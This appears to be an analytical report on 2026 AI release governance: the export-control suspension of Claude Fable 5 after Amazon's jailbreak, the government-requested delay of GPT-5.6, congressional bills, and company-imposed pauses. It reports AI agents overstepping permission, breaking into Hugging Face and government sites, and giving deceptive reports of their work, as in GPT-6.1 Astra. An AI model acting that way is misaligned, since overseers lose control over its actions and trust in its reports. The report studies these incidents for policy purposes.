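Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, and officials' later statements were general. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's model-testing group, which is in another part of the department. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licences, but Kessler said a letter of this kind did not need their agreement.

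According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the general fear among officials was that Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse the most advanced models, and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared such models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards added, so if those failed, any subscriber would have one of the best hacking tools in existence.

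Anthropic replied that the safeguards had not failed in any way that mattered. It had set them to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and argued that Amazon's technique had only got through requests within that margin. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

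Anthropic ran those comparisons itself while trying to get its product back on the market, but they are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified a worldwide cut-off. Government testers had also worked on the safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials had a chance to object before customers had the model.

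Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers a lawyer's defence of the government. Officials who hear that a jailbreak might give foreigners access to a powerful cyber tool cannot know at first how far the jailbreak goes, so the cautious course is to stop access and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days but a weaker one for eighteen days, because checking whether older models can do the same thing should not take that long.

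### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one. In return for having the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases Mythos, Fable and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

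Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. For models that clearly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to help them test both, and set aside computing power for government research.

None of these terms concerns nationality. Foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same day and on the same terms as Americans, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The nationality rule was most likely just the quickest legal way to take the model off the market. The government gained a say in later releases. The executive order leaves such cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic now risks new controls if it stops cooperating.

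### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. By the next day, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

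OpenAI complied on 26 June. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing The Information. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, the partners could use the model through the company's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July.

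The request probably explains most of those thirteen days. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards, and that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. But the post gives a second reason for a phased release, which is that tests cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. So OpenAI might have held a preview anyway, perhaps a shorter one with more customers.

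OpenAI also judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, stayed below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but never produced a complete attack. On ExploitBench, it roughly matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. The government and OpenAI could therefore agree on what the model could do and still disagree about whether that justified delaying its release.

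The preview also covered the two cheaper models. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, at half the price. All three new models did better on a test of exploit-writing when they had more time to reason, so Terra may have been more dangerous than that comparison suggests. Still, if the concern was Mythos-like ability, holding back Terra and the even smaller Luna probably did little for safety, and OpenAI gave no separate reason for holding them back.

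### An order and a request that is hard to refuse

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Access during the delay | None for Fable 5; some partners regained Mythos 5 after two weeks | Partners whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
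| Length | 19 days | 13 days |
| Challenge in court | A customer sued | No order to challenge |
| End | Written withdrawal, with conditions | OpenAI's announcement, after more government tests |

When Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law as it applied to GPT-5.6. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies don't need approval.

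Kessler was more candid in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, given that the scheme is voluntary. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI did not tell Cybersecurity Dive why it had complied. It received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival to withdraw a product worldwide, which any company would have taken into account. It may also have cooperated out of goodwill or to keep influence over future rules.

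A request like this counts as a government limit on a release date, even though the company can legally ignore it, because refusing could hurt the company more than waiting. OpenAI had to weigh a delay of a couple of weeks, with some customers already served, against the possibility of a sudden shutdown of indefinite length.

Officials who ask a company to limit a release, rather than order it to, don't need a legal theory that a court might reject, and they don't publish their reasons. They can also focus on the users who worry them without having to present the problem as one of foreign access. The company benefits too, since it keeps its partners and avoids a recall. Customers left off the list lose out. Those waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge in court, as customers shut out of Fable 5 did. They had only a blog post in which OpenAI said it would rather not restrict access.

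### Competitiveness, security and clear rules

Sacks, who had reportedly helped to soften the executive order, objected publicly after the request to OpenAI. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that America would win the AI race by favouring innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* collected similar reactions. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish", since investors may value a laboratory less if officials can delay its best product.

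The delays reduced American companies' lead over Chinese ones only slightly. A nineteen-day delay is about a tenth of Anthropic's 26-week lead over open-weight developers. Axios reported that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had already caught up in cybersecurity, but AISI had found a gap of at least four months when it tested GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 came out almost seven weeks after GPT-5.6 and nearly eight weeks after Fable 5's return.

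A better complaint is that the government's timing is unpredictable. A company can plan for a review that always takes 30 days, but not for a letter that might arrive on a Friday evening. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Foreign customers have the same problem. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

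Critics also doubted the government's motives, because it had already quarrelled with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, but called it "cartoonish" either way (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He pointed out that the same administration wanted to export advanced chips to China while barring Britons from American models.

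Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to delay a model with the same kind of capability, which makes simple revenge against Anthropic less likely but doesn't show that they treated the two companies equally. Others thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn also quotes, argued that a company that keeps advertising its model as a weapon should not be surprised when officials believe it.

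More than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that the ban on Anthropic's models was hindering legitimate defensive work. They had a point, since the directive also cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while open-source maintainers were still dealing with the backlog of flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

Anthropic itself wants a law that would let the government block releases. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes one modelled on aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would have to test every AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk of any of these, and the law would guard against political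 favouritism. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it. That suspicion is reasonable for any large company that asks for rules, but this proposal would also have applied to Anthropic's own Fable 5.

Members of both parties questioned the current method at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

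Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that if criteria are published, companies could train their models to do well on the tests. The classified tests in the executive order make this harder, but they also leave a developer unsure whether its next model will cross the government's threshold. A compromise is possible without a new law. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that Commerce could publish a technical threshold in a category that the export rules reserve for newly controlled items. Companies would then know which models concern the government, even if the exact tests stayed secret.

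### Who could block a release under the bills in Congress

Since September, members of Congress have proposed several answers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from that month that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Senator John Kennedy planned a "kill switch" bill, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had their own proposals, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three.

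By early December three proposals stood out, though none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what showing | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
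| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The new regulator, by withholding approval | None needed: no model could come out without approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; a draft) | The Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan; revised) | The government, through the new regulator | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to measure it against | Independent organisations |

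The main difference is what happens if nobody decides. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it, so a regulator with too few staff causes delay. Under a power to block, the model is released unless somebody objects in time, so the same shortage lets dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this second point about a similar plan, arguing that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier model. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two.

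Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But under the Act, Anthropic could not have sold Fable 5 on 9 June without approval, and officials would have had to raise their doubts before customers depended on the model.

The SAFE AI Act also includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Anthropic's tests were right that a much weaker model could reproduce the jailbreak's results, the jailbreak would probably not have met that standard, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. Officials with this power could still have made their request to OpenAI, and the company would have had reason to agree, knowing they could block a model.

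The SAFE AI Act would also regulate models before their public release. Evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it widely, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, and developers are likely to release several generations of models in that time.

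The FRONTIER Act began with broader support. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, is the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

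The White House has continued to act without Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

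## When companies stopped themselves: GPT-6.1 Astra and the delays of late 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model, because the new model had done worse on safety tests. Two months later Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the training of its next generation of models. No government had ordered either company to wait. The two were competing closely, so their delays are useful evidence of how much restraint companies can exercise under competition.

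### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI named two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model scored worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The model also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe.

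The alignment fault was at least partly about honesty. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed an account from *The New York Times*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, explained that an accurate report tells the user what the model did, including anything it could not complete.

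The two faults are worse together. Suppose a business asks an AI agent to correct its sales records, and the agent opens a locked file with a manager's password it found. If the agent reports this, the business can change the password. If it reports only that the records are now correct, nobody knows there is anything to fix.

Both faults came with an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Customers want an agent that keeps going when something fails, but such an agent may also treat a deliberate restriction as an obstacle to get around.

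OpenAI published too little for outsiders to judge the danger. Baronchelli pointed out that the information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying fault. A successor could therefore score better and still have the same problem in untested situations.

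### Delayed or dropped?

News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. AP reported a delay, while Moon wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release altogether.

Later releases make it fairly clear that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra as a product. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, recounts that the company released two cheaper models in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Terra. The next Astra was GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor when comparing the two. It went on sale on 17 November, so customers got a better Astra 50 days after the announcement. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, counted 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

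OpenAI probably did not spend all 50 days on safety. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Lowering the cost that far takes engineering unrelated to honesty or permission.

Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, gave confusing answers and stopped before tasks were finished. Trying to make a model less persistent might cause it to stop too early, but the complaints alone cannot establish that this was the cause. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.

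### OpenAI's cautious September

OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra more slowly than it could have. On 1 September it announced limits on the model's advanced hacking abilities, which were considerably greater than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), the company was especially careful because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the release began with selected customers on 3 September.

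OpenAI believed it was ahead at that point. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company described GPT-6 Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. A company with a lead can take the time to release in stages, so this launch fits Qi's prediction that firms take longer over large jumps in capability.

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. In September it paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", AP reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this second pause from 20 September to 1 October. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra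 came during this pause, so the pause may have added a few days to the wait for a successor.

Anthropic had stopped some of its own training over the summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Such criteria are a stronger commitment than an end date, because the pause can't end until the work is finished.

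### Anthropic's four measures

The reasons for Anthropic's later delays go back to September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. After the Hugging Face attack, he also feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, equally badly aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

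Amodei called the remedy pacing, which means slowing the training or release of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study in the time gained.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, described what Anthropic had done about it. Four of the measures affected the timing of models, each at a different stage of model development.

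| What Anthropic delayed | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until the classifiers that block misuse improved |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While staff tested it further and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable successors | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

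Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The six-week delay therefore concerned a model that did not yet exist. Some news reports confused this delay with the paused releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes Anthropic as withholding its latest model from the public for six weeks, although the article also quotes Amodei on the separate delays. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) makes the same mistake, but the article itself correctly describes a delay in training.

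The pretraining delay and the paused releases affected customers differently. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pretraining delay left the models on sale unaffected, so customers lost nothing on 30 November. They will notice that delay only when the next generation arrives, if at all. The paused releases did keep working models from customers, but Amodei tied those pauses to the quality of the safeguards, not to the six weeks.

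Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft, which would end the company's control over them as completely as publishing them would. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly limited access. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if it was not satisfied by January.

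### Technical limits or choices

GPT-6.1 Astra worked, and OpenAI could have sold it in September. Lowering the safety standard would have been enough to allow an earlier release, so the standard was a binding limit. OpenAI chose to wait, but how long it waited also depended on the state of the technology. If the company had known how to remove the faults in a day, it could have released the model the day after.

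Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison partly holds, since some faults are so serious that any sensible company would call the product unfinished. But the law sets a standard for brakes that applies to every carmaker, while OpenAI applied its own standard, which was partly relative because Jain's complaint was that the model was worse than the one before it. A rival whose last model overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-6.1 Astra could have considered Astra an improvement.

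OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. An agent that misuses a customer's accounts and then misreports what it did will lose that customer. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, served its users well, and the danger was to the people they might attack. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weaker evidence that a company will give up sales to protect strangers.

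The pretraining delay looks more like a free choice, because Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. But Anthropic may not have given anything up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Archimedes suggested that the company might have recently finished pretraining some models. If so, it could be spending the time and computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway.

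Outsiders cannot rule this out from the essay. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given evaluators from outside organisations "employee-like access" to its work, and these evaluators could check whether a training run had been planned for November. Moving more than 100 people off the teams that build models is better evidence of a real sacrifice, since those people would have been useful in either phase of the cycle.

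### What company safety policies promise

Companies write safety policies partly so that they already have a standard when a model is ready for release. Anthropic published the first, its responsible scaling policy. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company measures several categories of risk as its models grow, and must adopt stricter security and release measures as they reach certain levels. He said other companies followed within a few months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly, with levels such as "Critical".

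In these policies, companies mostly promise to follow a procedure in which they test for certain dangers, compare the results with their own thresholds, add safeguards and explain their reasoning. This is useful because outsiders can see whether a company did what it promised, but they cannot tell from the promise how much risk the company will accept after completing the steps.

A company can also rewrite the policy. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, it promised instead to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it was handling risks, PC Gamer reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can improve a policy, since researchers keep learning how to recognize dangerous models. But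 a company that can change its policy whenever it likes can also remove any limit it no longer wants to follow.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also shows how much the thresholds leave out. Jain's stated reason for withholding the model was worse test results, not a dangerous new level of ability. A company could fully follow a policy on catastrophic risks and still have to decide, case by case, how often an agent may exceed its instructions.

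The lack of a common standard has both scientific and political causes. Aviation regulators can count accidents over millions of flights by one type of aircraft. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and the disasters they most want to prevent have never happened, so regulators have no accident rate to use. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is not good enough to avoid them.

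Lifland would give government the power to make those decisions, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight of how it was made. Amodei agrees that companies should not decide alone. In November he called for the power to block releases to also cover internal training and deployment, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

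### Does competition make restraint impossible?

Anthropic argued in February that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Nine months later it delayed its next model anyway, with no agreement from its rivals. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when, in Reece's view, some of its users had already left for Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5. So competition does not force a company to release every model as soon as it can.

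The length of the delays is a better measure of how much freedom the companies had. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the table, "a few months" means three, and the lag for Chinese models is the four to seven months that AISI and Epoch AI have measured.

| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of the lead over Chinese models |
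|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training pause | 11 days | 12% | 5–9% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research | 14 days | 15% | 7–11% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 42 days | 46% | 20–34% |
| OpenAI's wait for another Astra | 50 days | 55% | 23–41% |

These shares are upper limits, because a delay in training may push back the release by fewer days, and rivals may be slow at the same time. A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, observed that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had set it back by about as much as Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's wait for a new Astra ended in the same month that Anthropic's delay began, so the two companies' relative positions may have changed little.

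Both delays were much shorter than the companies' lead over Chinese developers, and neither lasted longer than the gap between American rivals. Competition therefore seems to limit how long companies delay more than it stops them from delaying. The evidence is thin, however, because nobody has seen what a leading company would do if its safety work needed a year.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening of trading after Amodei announced the delay, Nolan reported, which suggests that investors did not expect it to do serious damage. The company had listed on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

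One morning's trading cannot show that investors reward caution. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have been buying because its models seemed so capable. They may also have thought six weeks was too short to matter. But any fall the announcement caused was too small to outweigh whatever else was moving the price, which gives executives who fear that shareholders will punish any delay an example to the contrary.

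Competition for staff can favour restraint. Amodei tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. He says that other companies nearly always become more interested in a practice after a few such messages, and he calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its importance. The messages would then be weaker evidence of what candidates want, but rivals might still copy the practice.

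Employees have also put pressure on the companies directly. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for more coordination on the speed of AI development. People at other frontier companies joined them. The request suggests that they doubted any one company could slow down enough alone. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government help, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

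Without an agreement, each company has to guess what the others will do next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the time to build serious controls, which he thought were still missing. Embedded evaluators could verify that a company had really stopped. If rivals trusted their reports, each would have less reason to suspect that its own pause was giving the others an advantage.

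### Are the delays too short to matter?

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because staff can improve their methods and run other experiments during the delay, so the training run that starts in January will be better than the one that would have started in November.

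By the same estimates, the 14-day wait would achieve more than a single postponement if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, because it would apply to every new model and each model helps to build the next. It would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The length of the wait matters because each model can help build the next. The two Astra models came out 75 days apart. If each new model depended entirely on help from the last, 14 extra days would lengthen that cycle by 19%, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lengthen it by 80% to 120%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. Lifland expects a legal wait of 60 to 90 days to delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly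 all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

All these forecasts come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They also measure only how long a delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if it hardly changed when those capabilities arrive. Anthropic gave better security as one of its two main reasons for waiting, so it would be unfair to judge the decision by the forecasts alone.

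Critics and Amodei also disagree about how to slow the whole field. One rule would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. Another would bar them from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safeguards were good enough. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to improve safety. Lifland prefers limits on computing. Such limits are easier to check than the quality of safeguards, but they slow companies equally, however careful they are.

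Mowshowitz objects to the race to the top itself. Anthropic tries to stay in the lead so that it can pull others towards better practices, but this also makes its rivals build powerful AI faster. If even the best company's safety work is badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then raising everyone to its level does too little to justify the extra speed. Amodei admits the tension, and also admits that a company can still influence others when it is not in front, though less strongly. The second admission makes staying ahead harder to justify, because a company that fell a few months behind might lose little influence.

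The disagreement over how much time is needed is larger than any of the delays so far. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He also puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, except in rare cases. To gain the time he wants, American companies would therefore have to lengthen that lead, slow down together with China, or accept that China might catch up. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead through export controls on chips while seeking an agreement on safety. Lifland, who thinks the work will take many years, wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that they are serious about a deal.

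## Models used inside a company and never sold

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic postponed models that they meant to sell. A company can also use a model internally and never offer it to anyone else. Anthropic disclosed such a model in its August 2026 risk report. The model, which it called Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

### Model 1 and Model 2

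The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July and describes two unreleased ones. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

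Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them. This explains Model 1 well enough, but it is a weaker explanation for Model 2, which is more than an experiment because staff rely on it every day. Anthropic did not say why it did not intend to release Model 2.

Mowshowitz suggests three possible reasons Model 2 was not released. It may be too specialised in Anthropic's own tasks, it may be too dangerous, or its release might speed up other developers. Danger seems the weakest reason, because Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with safeguards, and similar safeguards would probably have worked for a slightly better model. Anthropic may have thought the improvement was too small to justify preparing another product.

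The size of that improvement depends on the test. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The gap was larger on CoBench, which measures how well a model finds the causes of problems that arose in Anthropic's own work. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

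CoBench probably makes the gap look larger than it is in everyday work. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and the newer models can presumably solve most of those too. Mythos 5 also scored 4.5 points below the older Mythos Preview, so small differences may not mean much.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's summary that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

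### Why using a model can pay better than selling it

The largest potential gain from internal use is faster research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software. Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

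Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. In its example, companies triple their training computation each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective computation behind the best model grows ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase. Doubling the pace is harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

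*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that a lead measured in months could matter more as research speeds up, and the same figures show why. At ninefold annual growth, a model three months ahead has the equivalent of 1.7 times as much computation behind it, and at 81-fold growth it has three times as much. An internal model could therefore pull further ahead of the public one even if the company did not lengthen the delay between them.

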